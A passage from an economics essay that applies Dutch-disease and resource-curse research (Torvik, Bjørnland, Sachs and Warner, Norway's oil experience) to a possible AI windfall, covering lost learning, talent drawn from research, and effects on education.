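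In Torvik's model, a windfall that moves workers from the factory to the barbershops can speed up or slow down learning in either sector. Barbers learn faster if u is greater than a × v, meaning they gain more from their new colleagues than they lose from the smaller factory. The factory also learns faster if b × u is greater than v. If barbershop work generates little learning and barbers depend heavily on what the factory learns, both sectors learn more slowly.

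Torvik also warns against assuming that learning is fast in traded sectors. He notes that Norway's main exports besides oil and gas were fish and metals, while Nigeria's were cocoa and rubber. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, import restrictions had made manufacturing resemble a non-traded sector. A windfall in such a country could move workers into manufacturing rather than out of it.

His most surprising result is that a windfall does not change long-run growth if people are reluctant to replace T-shirts with haircuts. The elasticity of substitution between them has to be below 1, meaning that when T-shirts become 10% more expensive relative to haircuts, people buy less than 10% fewer of them relative to haircuts. With more barbers after the windfall, the barbershops learn faster relative to the factory than before. T-shirts become relatively harder to make, but people still want almost as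 many, so workers move back to the factory until both sectors learn at the same speed. Only one division of workers achieves this, and it depends on how much each sector learns and shares, not on the windfall.

But the economy can take many decades to reach the long run. In the 100-worker economy, let u be 0.02, v be 0.05, a be 0.4 and b be zero. Productivity then grows by 2.0% a year in both sectors when 60 people cut hair and 40 make T-shirts. The windfall lowers the factory's productivity growth to 1.4% and leaves the barbers' at 2.0%. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, it takes about 95 years for half of the 12 workers who left the factory to return.

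Eventually all 12 return, and both sectors grow at 2.0% again. By then the factory is 56% less productive than it would have been without the windfall. People get as many haircuts as they would have, but a third fewer T-shirts, even counting those the windfall pays for. So a windfall can leave long-run growth unchanged and still make a country much poorer.

The real exchange rate is also misleading here. In Torvik's model it rises at first, as in other models of Dutch disease, but ends up lower than before the windfall. In the example, the price of a haircut falls from one T-shirt to 0.44 T-shirts only because the factory has become much worse at making T-shirts, though the fall would look like a recovery of competitiveness.

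With an elasticity of 1, people spend fixed shares of their income on each good, as they do in the original 100-worker economy. Workers then don't return to the factory while the windfall lasts, and the effect on growth is generally permanent. With an elasticity above 1, differences in learning reinforce themselves because consumers switch to whatever is becoming cheaper and workers follow, until the economy specializes in one sector. Torvik notes that even a temporary windfall can then permanently push a country that was close to the tipping point into the other specialization.

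### When the booming sector teaches

In the models so far, producing the windfall takes no labor. Bjørnland, Thorsrud and Torvik (2019), in *Dutch Disease Dynamics Reconsidered*, object that people have to build the platforms and steer the drills, and that these people learn from their work too. They give the example of Norway, where textile manufacturing lost ground to industries that serve offshore oil. They write that it would be difficult to argue that experience in making textiles raises productivity more than experience in deep-sea technology.

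Their model adds an oil-service sector that learns from its own work and passes part of what it learns to the other two sectors. In the 100-worker economy, the factory has 18 workers left after the booming sector hires 10 people. If only those 18 add to productivity, growth falls to 0.9% and the initial 20% gain lasts about 17 years. But the 10 people in the booming sector may also be learning, as oil-service workers do in the model.

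| | No windfall | Windfall of 20 | Windfall of 20, boom hires 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in other traded production | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| Yearly growth if the booming sector teaches nothing | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Yearly growth if it teaches as much per worker as the factory | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Yearly growth if it teaches 2.2 times as much per worker | 2.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Income after 30 years if the booming sector teaches nothing | 181 | 182 | 157 |

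The factory has lost 22 workers, so to keep growth at 2.0%, each of the booming sector's 10 workers has to teach 2.2 times as much as a factory worker did. If they only match the factory workers, they make up for their own absence from the factory but not for the 12 people who became barbers. The fewer people a boom employs, the more each of them has to teach. If 12 people still became barbers, each worker would have to teach 3.4 times as much in a boom that employed 5 people, and 1.6 times as much in one that employed 20. A data center with a very small staff could hardly make up for lost factory learning through what its staff learn, though the AI systems it runs might make up for it.

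The requirement is much lower for the two countries together. If the booming sector hires 10 people and sells 30 worth of AI services to the second country, customers there have less to spend on haircuts and T-shirts. The two countries together then have 6 fewer barbers and 4 fewer T-shirt makers than before the boom. If knowledge crosses borders, the 10 AI workers have to replace the learning of only 4 factory workers, so each needs to teach only 0.4 times as much as a factory worker. If each AI worker taught as much as a factory worker, the boom would slow growth in the AI sector's own country if knowledge stayed there, but would raise growth slightly for the two countries together if knowledge spread freely.

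Bjørnland and colleagues distinguish between a higher oil price and more oil activity. When the price rises, people have more to spend and some workers move from the factory to the barbershops, but no new drilling starts. The oil-service sector employs fewer people for a while, because it becomes more productive relative to the factory. Income may end up lower despite the higher price. When a country extracts more oil, the oil-service sector hires more people and learns more. If that learning is strong and spreads to other sectors, income is likely to end up higher. Estimates for Norway, discussed in the next section, fit this pattern.

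For a country that exports chips, a shortage that doubles chip prices is like a rise in the oil price, and a new chip factory is like a new oil field. Whether the learning stays in the country also depends on who does the work. Bjørnland and colleagues suggest that countries with weak institutions, such as Angola and Venezuela, typically import their oil services. These countries get the spending effect without the experience. Similarly, a country whose residents own shares in foreign AI companies receives dividends, but its engineers learn nothing from those companies' work.

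They claim in their abstract that natural resources are likely to have positive growth effects. But in their model, as in Torvik's earlier work, the long-run growth rate is the same for a large boom as for a small one. Growth speeds up only while the economy moves to a higher level of income. However, a booming sector that generates more learning per worker does raise long-run growth. So the kind of work a boom brings matters more for long-run growth than how much money it earns.

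Reisinezhad (2023), in *The Dutch disease revisited*, reaches a different result by assuming that spillovers from the resource sector increase with resource income. A larger boom can then raise growth permanently. The assumption makes sense if income is rising because firms have developed better drilling technology, but not if only the world price has gone up. His data on 152 countries from 1970 to 2019 show that booms are associated with slower growth in resource-rich countries and faster growth in resource-poor ones. In resource-rich countries, then, spillovers from the booming sector don't seem strong enough to outweigh the lost learning.

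### Which losses of learning would matter

The third premise of the argument about AI is that the shrinking sectors produce knowledge that others use without paying for it. In the models, the shrinkage lowers growth only if the workers who leave would have produced more of this knowledge in their old jobs than in their new ones. The average for a whole sector can be misleading because the workers who leave may not be typical. If a windfall closes factories that stopped improving years ago and spares those that are still experimenting, the country can lose a third of its factory workers but very little of its learning. If the windfall instead drives up engineers' pay, as the AI boom might, the country could lose a lot of learning even if only a few engineers leave the sector.

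The harm from a shrinking sector also depends on how far its knowledge spreads. Only knowledge that spreads beyond the firm counts here, and Torvik assumes that each firm is too small to consider its own contribution to learning. As a result, the sector that generates the most learning usually employs too few people even before a windfall, and a windfall that shrinks it makes this worse. But if the knowledge reaches every country at once, a single country loses little when its factories move abroad. The worry about Dutch disease in one country is therefore strongest for knowledge that spreads locally, such as the know-how of suppliers and skilled workers who move between nearby firms. A country can get knowledge published in journals from elsewhere, but the whole world loses if people everywhere stop producing it.

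Finally, real factories may lose knowledge while nobody is using it. The equations of Torvik and of Bjørnland and colleagues don't allow for this, since learning can slow down in them but productivity never falls. If the factory in the 100-worker economy also lost 1% of its productivity every year during a ten-year windfall, and this affected the barbers too, productivity would end up about 15% lower instead of 6%.

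On the other hand, firms that have fallen behind can sometimes catch up by copying those that kept going. If the country could close a tenth of the remaining gap each year after the windfall ended, it would make up half of the 6% loss in about seven years. Copying is easier when the methods are written down and foreign firms are willing to sell machines or licenses, and harder when the skill depends on teams that worked together for years and have since split up.

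## What happened to industry and productivity after past windfalls

Economists have studied whether windfalls shrink other traded sectors, lower productivity and reduce long-run income. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. A boom can shrink a country's manufacturing without making its workers less productive, and a country can grow slowly after finding oil because of a civil war rather than because its factory workers learned less. The evidence that other traded sectors shrink is the strongest, though they often shrink only as a share of the economy. The evidence that productivity falls is much weaker, and studies of long-run income contradict each other.

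### Resource exporters and slow growth

In the seventeenth century the Netherlands, which had few natural resources, overtook Spain, even though Spain was receiving large amounts of gold and silver from its colonies. *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner, 1997) gives this as an early example of resource wealth failing to make a country grow. The comparison concerns only long-run income, and it is weak evidence even for that, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

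Sachs and Warner's own test covers far more countries. They compared each country's exports of farm products, minerals and fuels in 1970, as a share of GDP, with its growth per person of working age over the next 20 years. Among countries that started equally rich, those whose resource exports were higher by 16% of GDP (one standard deviation) grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly. Their lowest estimate is about 0.6 points. Over 20 years, the first gap would leave the country with higher resource exports 26% poorer than the other, and the second would leave it 12% poorer.

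The result held after controlling for investment, openness to trade, the rule of law and changes in export prices. It also held for the 1970s alone, when rising commodity prices should have favored these countries. Sachs and Warner (2001) later cited two studies that rank natural resources among the ten most robust variables in growth research.

Sachs and Warner also tested whether other industries shrink. In countries that relied on resources, manufacturing exports grew more slowly and services were larger relative to manufacturing, as models of Dutch disease predict. Manufacturing and services together also grew more slowly, so slow growth in mining and farming cannot fully explain these countries' slow growth. None of these results measures learning, and Sachs and Warner call the view that manufacturing has larger spillovers than other activities "somewhat speculative".

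### Dependence, abundance and windfalls

Resource exports can be a high share of a country's GDP because the exports are large or because the rest of the economy is small. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of copper. One has successful factories and a GDP of $100 billion. In the other, the factories have failed and GDP is $50 billion. Copper exports are 10% of GDP in the first country and 20% in the second, so the second looks twice as rich in copper. If the policies that ruined its factories also slow its later growth, a regression of growth on this share will wrongly attribute the slowdown to copper.

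To address this problem, Sachs and Warner added each country's growth in the 1960s to the regression, which should pick up some of the effect of long-standing bad policies. The link remained. They also found slower growth in countries with more land per person, a measure that does not depend on GDP. However, Ding and Field found in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* that one measure of resources was associated with slower growth and another with faster growth. When they estimated a model with three equations instead of one, the effects of resources disappeared.

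A second problem, which matters more for AI, is that Sachs and Warner's measure counts coffee and cotton in the same way as oil. Coffee growers may earn barely more than it takes to keep them growing coffee, so their export income includes hardly any windfall. When Sachs and Warner removed the 11 oil exporters from a sample of 71 countries, the estimated effect was about as strong as before. The slow growth may therefore have come from relying on raw materials in general, and oil rents may have had little to do with it.

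Seventy-one countries is also a small sample for separating the effect of resources from everything else that affects growth, and the countries are not independent of each other. Economic Research Forum's *Don't blame the abundance of oil* criticizes the early studies for ignoring this dependence. If the oil price collapses, 20 exporters may all have a bad decade, but that is closer to one independent observation than to 20. However, missing data probably made the link between resources and slow growth look weaker. Sachs and Warner had to leave out several oil economies. They report separate figures for seven of them, and the fastest-growing, Oman, grew by only 0.69% a year.

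### Which other causes of growth to include

The answer also depends on which other variables the regression includes. One economist might include schooling and religion, another investment and inflation, and they might get opposite results for oil. Bayesian model averaging estimates many possible regressions and averages their results, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Suppose three regressions put the effect of oil on yearly growth at −1, 0 and +0.5 points, and their weights are 20%, 30% and 50%. The weighted average is +0.05 points, whereas an economist who ran only the first regression would have concluded that oil lowers yearly growth by a full point.

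Arin and Braunfels (2018), in *The resource curse revisited*, applied this method to 91 countries from 1970 to 2014, considering 54 possible causes of growth. They found no resource curse. Countries with higher oil rents as a share of GDP grew faster over the whole period. Within countries over shorter periods, they found neither a curse nor a benefit.

This does not directly contradict Sachs and Warner, who studied a shorter period and a much wider range of exports. Oil rents are closer to a windfall, so the newer result is more relevant to AI. But it has the same problem as the copper example, because rents as a share of GDP rise when the rest of the economy does badly. The averaging weights also depend partly on assumptions made before looking at the data, and Steel (2019) warns in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* that the weights can be quite sensitive to these assumptions however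 large the sample is.

With a third co-author, the same two economists then got a different answer for the medium run. Arin, Braunfels and Zenker (2019), in *On the Transmission Channels for the Resource Curse*, divided 1970–2014 into five-year periods and compared each of 112 countries with itself over time. This removes anything about a country that never changes, such as its location. They also let the effect of oil rents vary with the growth of the oil price. At a constant price, extra oil rents worth 10% of GDP went with growth that was about 2.4 points lower a year. The effect disappears when the price grows at about half its average rate in their data. At the average rate, the same rents go with growth that is about 2 points higher. (These figures leave out some small effects of institutions.)

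Such large swings within a few years are unlikely to come from learning, because factories do not lose and regain know-how every time the oil price moves. Arin and colleagues also found no robust effect of oil rents when they did not let the effect vary with other conditions. Their evidence for a medium-run curse therefore depends on how they treat oil prices.

Their study provides little evidence on whether other traded sectors shrink. They wanted to include manufacturing and agriculture as shares of GDP, but missing data would have cut their sample by roughly 40%, and the change of sample alone altered the results. They report no evidence of crowding out mostly because they lacked data.

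Across countries, whether resource wealth appears to raise or lower long-run income depends on how resources are measured, which period is studied and which other variables are included. These results don't rule out lasting harm, but they give little reason to expect it from every large windfall.

### Norway before and after oil

When Norway found oil in the North Sea in 1969, its GDP per person was 65% of Sweden's. By 2014 it was almost 150%, according to Bjørnland and colleagues, which means it grew on average about 1.9 percentage points a year faster than Sweden's. Over the same period, the share of workers in traded sectors fell considerably faster in Norway than in Sweden, yet productivity in the whole economy grew faster. Norway's traded sectors therefore shrank as a share of employment without the loss of income that was expected to follow.

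The comparison has a weakness because Norwegian GDP includes oil production. A country can overtake its neighbor by selling oil even if its other industries learn nothing.

Bjørnland and colleagues address this by looking at productivity in 33 sectors from 1985 to 2016. They first estimate how much of each quarter's change in oil prices and in Norwegian oil activity was a surprise, given recent prices, activity and industrial production in the large rich economies. They assume that a surprise in Norway cannot move the world price in the same quarter. This lets them treat the remaining unexplained changes in Norwegian activity as the effects of events such as the opening of a new field. They then track each sector's output per worker after either kind of surprise.

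Three years after a rise in oil activity, productivity was higher in nearly all sectors, but three years after a rise in the oil price, it had hardly changed in most of them. This fits the view that people learn from doing the work and not from receiving the money. The effect of oil activity was stronger from about 2000, roughly three decades after oil was discovered, which suggests that the country took a long time to build up the relevant knowledge.

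Productivity rose most in traded sectors, which seems to contradict Dutch disease, but Bjørnland and colleagues grouped oil-related industries with manufacturing, so firms that supply the oil fields account for some of the rise. Output per worker is also an imperfect measure of learning, because it rises when a shipyard gets more orders for the same staff or buys better cranes, even if nobody has learned anything. The study is good evidence that the boom did not lower productivity in Norway within a few years, but weaker evidence that learning raised it.

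Bjørnland and Leif Anders Thorsrud also compared Norway with Australia, which had a mining boom. On the LSE business blog, they report that output, employment and productivity outside the resource sector rose for a long time after a boom in both countries. Construction and business services gained most. Manufacturing also grew, but by less, so its share of the economy fell. This could not happen in the 100-worker economy, where everyone already had a job, but Norway and Australia evidently had some room to employ more people.

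After one to two years, resource booms accounted for 43–50% of the variation in productivity outside the resource sector in Norway, but only 5–6% in Australia. For output, the shares were 25–30% in Norway and 10–15% in Australia. These figures measure how much of the variation the booms explain, not how much they raised productivity or output. Still, they are a reason not to assume that other industries learn as much from every successful boom as Norway's seem to have done.

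### Booms within one country

Comparing places within one country avoids many of the problems of comparing Norway with Nigeria, because the places share a currency, a legal system and a central bank. The best-known recent study of this kind is Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston's *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?* (2018), which examines how oil and gas booms affected local economies in the United States.

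Other economists cite it for opposite purposes. Bjørnland and colleagues count it among the evidence that the American shale boom benefited local industries without crowding out manufacturing. Arin and colleagues list it with research in which booms raised wages, smaller manufacturers closed and the survivors had to adapt. Both can be true because a boom affects factories differently. A factory that makes drill pipes gains orders when drilling starts nearby. A furniture factory in the same area has to pay the higher wages but can't raise its prices, because it competes with factories in places without oil. Total manufacturing may grow even if the furniture factory closes, but the total would not show whether nearby firms had learned more from that factory than they do from the pipe factory.

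Arin and colleagues also mention research that found oil discoveries in Brazil had positive spillovers on manufacturing. Local studies like these are good evidence of whether firms near a boom expand or close, but they do not show how a windfall affects a whole country. Much of the profit from a Texas well goes to shareholders elsewhere, so the area around the well gets only part of the spending effect. Workers can also move to Texas from other states, which limits the rise in wages but takes workers away from employers in those states. A study that compares Texas with those states could then count their loss as a gain for Texas.

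### Institutions as an explanation

The most common explanation for why some countries do well after windfalls and others do badly is the quality of their institutions, meaning the courts, laws and political rules that limit what powerful people can take. The usual reference is *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) by Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik. Arin and colleagues summarize it as finding that resources slow growth where institutions are poor, and finding no evidence that they do so where institutions are good. Bjørnland and colleagues cite it for the stronger claim that resources raise total income where institutions are strong.

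Suppose a talented manager can earn 10 by running a workshop or 15 by using her contacts in the ministry to get an oil license. If courts and auditors make the second option impossible, she runs the workshop. Otherwise, she and others like her stop producing anything and compete for a share of the oil money. The oil then reduces output in a country without such checks, but adds to it in a country that has them.

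The harm in the example comes from people fighting over money, and it would occur even if nobody learned anything in the workshops. If weak institutions explain most of the disappointing cases, those cases provide little evidence that AI windfalls would slow growth through lost learning. The two explanations may overlap, since countries with weak institutions may also learn less because they import their oil services, but Venezuela's poor performance, for example, cannot simply be counted as evidence for Dutch disease.

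Sachs and Warner found that resource exporters grew more slowly even after controlling for the rule of law. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because their test measures only the average effect of resources. Suppose resources raise yearly growth by 1 point in countries with good courts and lower it by 3 points in countries with bad ones, and half the countries are of each kind. On average, resources lower growth by 1 point. A regression that includes the quality of courts only as a separate cause of growth will give roughly that average. Researchers can find that resources help half of the countries only if they let the effect of resources vary with the quality of the courts.

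Arin and Braunfels ran such a test, and their conclusion became more cautious over time. *Oil Wealth and Economic Growth Revisited*, the working-paper version (Arin 2017), concludes that good institutions are necessary for oil to raise growth. The 2018 article says the benefit "may be conditional" on them. Arin and Braunfels read the estimate for institutions in the 2019 study as having the expected sign, but it is only about half as large as its margin of uncertainty. The sign is also open to doubt, because they measure institutions with Freedom House's ratings of political freedom, which give the freest countries the lowest numbers. The estimate supports their reading only if they reversed that scale.

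Comparisons within Africa may provide better evidence. According to *Margin Play* (2026), a study of oil exploration off northern Brazil, in 2023 Roland Hodler, Michael Lechner and Paul Raschky studied 3,800 districts south of the Sahara. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect varies from place to place, and found that resource rents did more good where institutions were stronger. They could compare many more places than the cross-country studies could, but local benefits don't necessarily add up to national ones.

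Resource wealth may also change institutions. Arin and colleagues cite several studies that found it weakened them and several others that found no significant damage. If oil money corrupts a country's courts, it is misleading to treat the quality of those courts as if it predated the oil.

Another explanation, from *Don't blame the abundance of oil*, is that oil revenue rises and falls sharply and governments respond badly. For example, they might hire thousands of people in a good year and dismiss them in a bad one. This is plausible, but support for it is mixed. Sachs and Warner found no significant effect when they added the volatility of export and import prices to their regression, and Arin and colleagues found no sign that oil rents did more harm in periods when the oil price was more volatile.

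### What the successful cases had, and whether AI has it

Norway is the best-documented success, and local people did much of the work there. Foreign companies dominated exploration at first, but Norwegians gradually took over more of it, partly because the government insisted on their participation. Taiwan is better placed with chips than Norway was with oil, since its own engineers already run the factories. The United States likewise has many of the people who design AI systems. A country that only rents land to a foreign data center has much less chance to learn from the boom, even if the rent is high.

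Norway also built on skills it already had. Shipyards that used to build ordinary vessels moved into offshore technology, and welders gained experience in complex deep-sea work. AI firms hire programmers, electricians and engineers whose skills many other industries use, so what they learn could spread widely if they later change jobs, though they may not do so while AI firms pay so much more than everyone else. If the stronger effects in Norway took about 30 years to appear, an AI boom that ends after ten may have little lasting effect.

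Strong institutions are probably the easiest of these conditions to meet, because most of the countries that earn the largest AI profits had working courts and tax offices long before the boom. But those institutions may face a different task than they did in resource booms. Governments usually received most of the rents from natural resources, as Sachs and Warner note, so the main problem was to keep officials from stealing or wasting them. AI profits go first to private companies, and a country that audits its ministries well can still fail to stop a rich company from lobbying for rules that keep competitors out.

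High prices are the condition that AI is least likely to meet for long. In the 2019 study by Arin and colleagues, oil-dependent countries did well when oil prices were rising. If competition pushes down the price of AI services, the exporting country loses part of a windfall it may already have built its economy around. Sachs and Warner describe a similar mistake in the 1970s and 1980s, when forecasts of commodity prices were too optimistic and governments invested in large projects that proved hugely inefficient once prices fell short of the forecasts.

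## How a windfall could draw people and money away from research and education

The T-shirt makers in the 100-worker economy learned by making T-shirts, but research happens only if someone decides to pay for it. A university or company sets a budget and hires specialists, who may have trained for ten years and are hard to replace. It can also end a project, or move the specialists to a different one, within months. A windfall can therefore harm research by changing what these specialists work on, even if no factory closes. It can also help research, because a richer country can afford to hire more researchers.

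### What it costs to lose researchers

Economists often describe research with an equation for the production of ideas:

New knowledge per year = c × R × A^φ

R is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of knowledge and c is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, as the microscope did for biologists, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

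Growth of knowledge = c × R × A^(φ − 1)

Suppose knowledge grows by 2.0% a year, and then 20% of researchers leave for good. In both cases below, growth falls to 1.6% at first.

If φ is 1, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model, A drops out of the second equation and growth stays at 1.6%, which is a growth effect. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that research staffs had grown enormously without a matching rise in growth, which suggests that φ is below 1. In that case, growth recovers to 2.0% because the remaining researchers can make some of the easier discoveries their former colleagues would have made, so the loss is only a level effect.

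The size of this effect depends on the long-run elasticity, 1/(1 − φ), which is the percentage by which knowledge eventually rises when the number of researchers is 1% higher. If φ is −2, the elasticity is one third, and 20% fewer researchers would eventually leave knowledge at 0.8^(1/3), or about 93%, of what it would have been. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) also estimated an elasticity of about one third for the American economy.

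| Years after 20% of researchers leave | Loss of knowledge if φ is −2 | Loss of knowledge if φ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 4% |
| 30 | 6% | 11% |
| 100 | 7% | 33% |

The two cases look almost the same for the first ten years, so early data would not show which one a country is in. If the researchers come back after ten years, the 4% loss is permanent when φ is 1, but when φ is −2, half of the 3% loss disappears within about 12 years and the rest disappears later.

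A growth effect is still possible when φ is −2, because the number of researchers then has to grow by 6% a year to keep knowledge growing by 2%. If their number grows by only 4.5%, perhaps because there are fewer people to teach new researchers, knowledge grows by 1.5%. Training fewer researchers every year therefore does damage that keeps increasing, unlike the limited damage from hiring away a fifth of them once.

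The 7% figure is based on the assumption that all researchers are equally productive. If the 20% who left had been producing half of all new ideas, knowledge would end up 21% lower. Another assumption is that researchers leave in every country at once. If only one country, with 5% of the world's researchers, loses a fifth of them, the world loses 1% of its researchers and knowledge eventually ends up 0.3% lower.

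### Where able people go

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) explain in *The Allocation of Talent* why one industry can attract so many of the most talented people. An inventor can sell the same product to everyone, while a surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day. Very talented people therefore earn most where the market is large, where one person's work can serve much of it, and where they are paid a good part of the money they make for their employer, and AI companies meet all three conditions.

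In their basic model, each year's technology equals last year's multiplied by the ability of the best entrepreneur. If the best one can improve it by 3%, the economy grows by 3%. If everyone who could improve it by more than 1% takes a job outside business, growth falls to 1%, however many entrepreneurs are left. It is extreme to assume that growth depends only on the best entrepreneur, but the assumption shows why losing a few people might matter. The worst case is when the most able people go into rent seeking, meaning work that mostly transfers wealth from others. The chemist Lavoisier, for example, worked mainly as a tax collector.

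But much of the work at AI companies is not rent seeking, and Murphy and colleagues also model two productive sectors that compete for talent. In this model, the most talented people go to the sector where firms can grow largest, so productivity grows faster there and more slowly in the other. If people spend half their income on each sector's products, and productivity grows by 3% in one and 1% in the other, living standards grow by about 2%. If the two groups of entrepreneurs swapped sectors, the average would stay the same. So when talented people move into AI, other industries may improve more slowly without slowing the economy as a whole. The economy loses if AI firms profit mostly at other people's expense, or if less of what talented people discover reaches other firms once they work in AI.

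Murphy and colleagues found that countries with a larger share of engineering students grew faster, and those with a larger share of law students grew more slowly. This is weak evidence that students' choice of subject affects growth, because students have a good reason to study engineering when their country is building a lot of factories.

### Did finance take scientists from industry?

Finance is the closest precedent for AI, because it also grew quickly and paid skilled people very well. *Why does financial sector growth crowd out real economic growth?* (Cecchetti and Kharroubi, 2013) models the competition for such workers. Suppose a physicist could work for a bank or for a company that makes medical scanners. At the bank, she might help recover more money from borrowers who default, which lets the bank lend more, mostly to people with good collateral, such as property developers. Cheap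 loans then draw other entrepreneurs into property, where they don't need physicists. If the scanner company hires her instead, it invests in research, which is poor collateral, so banks gain less from hiring physicists. The same country can end up in either situation, but productivity grows more slowly when the banks employ the physicists.

They then compared 33 manufacturing industries in 15 rich countries from 2000 to 2008. By most of their measures, productivity grew 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points a year more slowly in a research-intensive industry in a country where finance grew fast than in an industry with little research in a country where finance grew slowly. This difference is very large, since average productivity growth in the sample was 2.1%.

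However, Cecchetti and Kharroubi did not observe anyone changing jobs. They used an industry's research spending as a sign of its need for skilled workers, and they note that their results for research-intensive industries are less robust than those for industries that depend on outside finance. The abstract of a later version of *Why does financial sector growth crowd out real economic growth?*, published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, explains the slowdown through collateral and doesn't mention skilled workers. The study is reasonable evidence that financial booms hurt research-intensive industries, but it only weakly supports the idea that this happens because financial firms hire the researchers.

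Marin and Vona (2017), in *Finance and the Misallocation of Scientific, Engineering and Mathematical Talent*, describe American finance as attracting the brightest graduates in these fields. But Shu (2016), in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?*, found that the science and engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who chose finance were on average not the ones most likely to invent something. A grade average one standard deviation higher was associated with 40% more patents after college and a 44% lower chance of starting out in finance.

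Shu also examined the financial crisis of 2008–09, when jobs in finance became scarce. Only about 3–4% of first-year students changed their choice of major in response, and those who did had below-average academic records. So finance seems to have drawn few of the best inventors away from engineering, at least at MIT.

This is less reassuring for AI. Shu suggests that finance valued general analytic and social skills more than deep knowledge of one subject. AI companies want people who have already done good research in their field, so they are more likely than finance firms to hire the people whose departure would hurt research most.

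### Does more money mean more research?

A windfall also affects who funds research and what return it brings. In *Natural Resources, Innovation, and Growth*, Papyrakis and Gerlagh (2004) model people who receive income from a natural resource. This income lets them work less, and a smaller share of the work they still do goes into innovation. Both changes slow growth.

Peretto (2012), in *Resource Abundance, Growth and Welfare*, shows that resource wealth can also speed up innovation. In his model, manufacturers innovate more when their customers have more to spend, so the effect depends on how far the resource's price falls when there is more of it. Suppose a country has 20% more to sell. If the price falls by 10%, its income from the resource rises by 8% and customers have more to spend. If the price falls by 30%, that income falls by 16% and they have less. Competition between AI firms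 could also leave customers with less to spend if it pushed down prices faster than sales grew.

Customers' extra spending helps only the innovators whose products they buy. In the 100-worker economy, suppose a research project that costs 10 would save 0.3 on each T-shirt. Without the windfall, the factory makes 40 T-shirts and would save 12, so the project is worthwhile. With the windfall of 20, it makes only 28 and would save 8.4, so the owner cancels the project. Another project, which also costs 10, would save 0.15 on each haircut. The windfall raises its total savings from 9 to 10.8, so it now goes ahead. Research spending is the same as before, and the country is worse off only if other firms would have learned more from the T-shirt project than from the haircut project. A company that sells worldwide would be little affected by the change in its home market.

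Higher interest rates are more of a threat to research in general, because research takes so long to pay off. A discovery that will earn 200 in ten years is worth about 123 today at an interest rate of 5%, but only about 102 at 7%. If the research costs 110, it is worth funding at 5% but not at 7%. Companies that pay for research from their own profits face the same choice, since they could lend that money instead.

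The boom has clearly paid for a great deal of research, at least within AI. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Google spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory alone, as much as the American government allocated to non-defense academic research on AI. By 2024, companies were producing 90% of notable AI models. The effect on growth depends on whether other people can use what these companies learn, and on what the researchers would otherwise have worked on.

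### Would governments still pay for schools?

Gylfason argued in *Natural Resources, Education, and Economic Development* (2001) that resource wealth leads countries to neglect education. Where natural resources made up more of national wealth, governments spent less of national income on education and fewer young people went to secondary school. As in the copper example, though, a high resource share may only mean that a country has little other wealth. Stijns found in *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation* (2006) that countries with more mineral wealth tended to have more education. Oil money can pay for schools, but whether it does seems to depend on the government.

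Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect a worse effect from AI. They argue that states and companies have invested in people because they needed their work. A Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), describes the concern as AI becoming the dominant factor of production and reducing the incentive to invest in people. A state living on AI income would then have little reason to educate its people, much as an oil state can do without its citizens' taxes.

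The income itself may not draw money away from education. Suppose a year of schooling costs the government 10 and raises a pupil's future wages by 50 in today's money, of which the government collects 30%, or 15, in tax. Even a government that cares only about revenue has reason to fund that schooling. If it then receives a huge windfall from AI, both the 10 and the 15 may matter less to it, but it still gets back more than it spends.

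If AI makes people's work less valuable, so that schooling adds only 20 to wages, the government collects 6, and a government that cares only about revenue stops paying for schooling that costs 10. The country still loses, because it gives up 20 to save 10. Once schooling adds less than 10, cutting it no longer lowers income, unless educated people also produce knowledge that others use. With a 30% tax, the cuts therefore reduce income if schooling adds between 10 and about 33. The intelligence curse is therefore mainly a problem of displacement by automation, and it would hurt growth most while people's work is still fairly valuable.

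A second reply is that governments care about more than revenue. Voters want schools for their children, and in a democracy they can insist on them even if AI firms pay most of the taxes. Norway kept educating its citizens after it found oil. The best answer is that voters' influence may itself depend on their work, since people whose work nobody needs cannot threaten to strike. Oil states offer only limited evidence on this, because even the richest still need doctors, teachers and soldiers. But if people did lose their political influence this way, there would probably be worse consequences than slower growth.

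### AI researchers who leave universities

Finance and oil offer only indirect evidence of how an AI windfall might affect research, but there is now direct evidence on AI researchers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked scientific papers to American employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Industry employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019.

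Pay at the top rose even faster. In 2015 dollars, the top 1% in industry earned at least about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. In universities, the same threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, while the gap for scientists in general grew 75%. Most academic AI researchers still stay where they are, though the share who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s.

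*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tests whether companies seek out the best researchers. It compares people whose first submission to a leading AI conference was accepted with similar people whose first submission was rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. AI differs in this respect from finance, which MIT's best science students tended to avoid.

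It is less certain that these researchers leave for the higher pay. Universities cannot match the computing power of large companies, and some researchers may leave because they could not do the same work on a campus. If so, raising professors' salaries would bring few of them back, and some of the discoveries they make at companies would not have happened at a university.

### Do they still share what they learn?

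Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved to industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry wrote about 64% fewer papers and received more than six times as many patents. A patent only partly substitutes for a paper. Anyone can read it, but competitors may need permission to use the invention.

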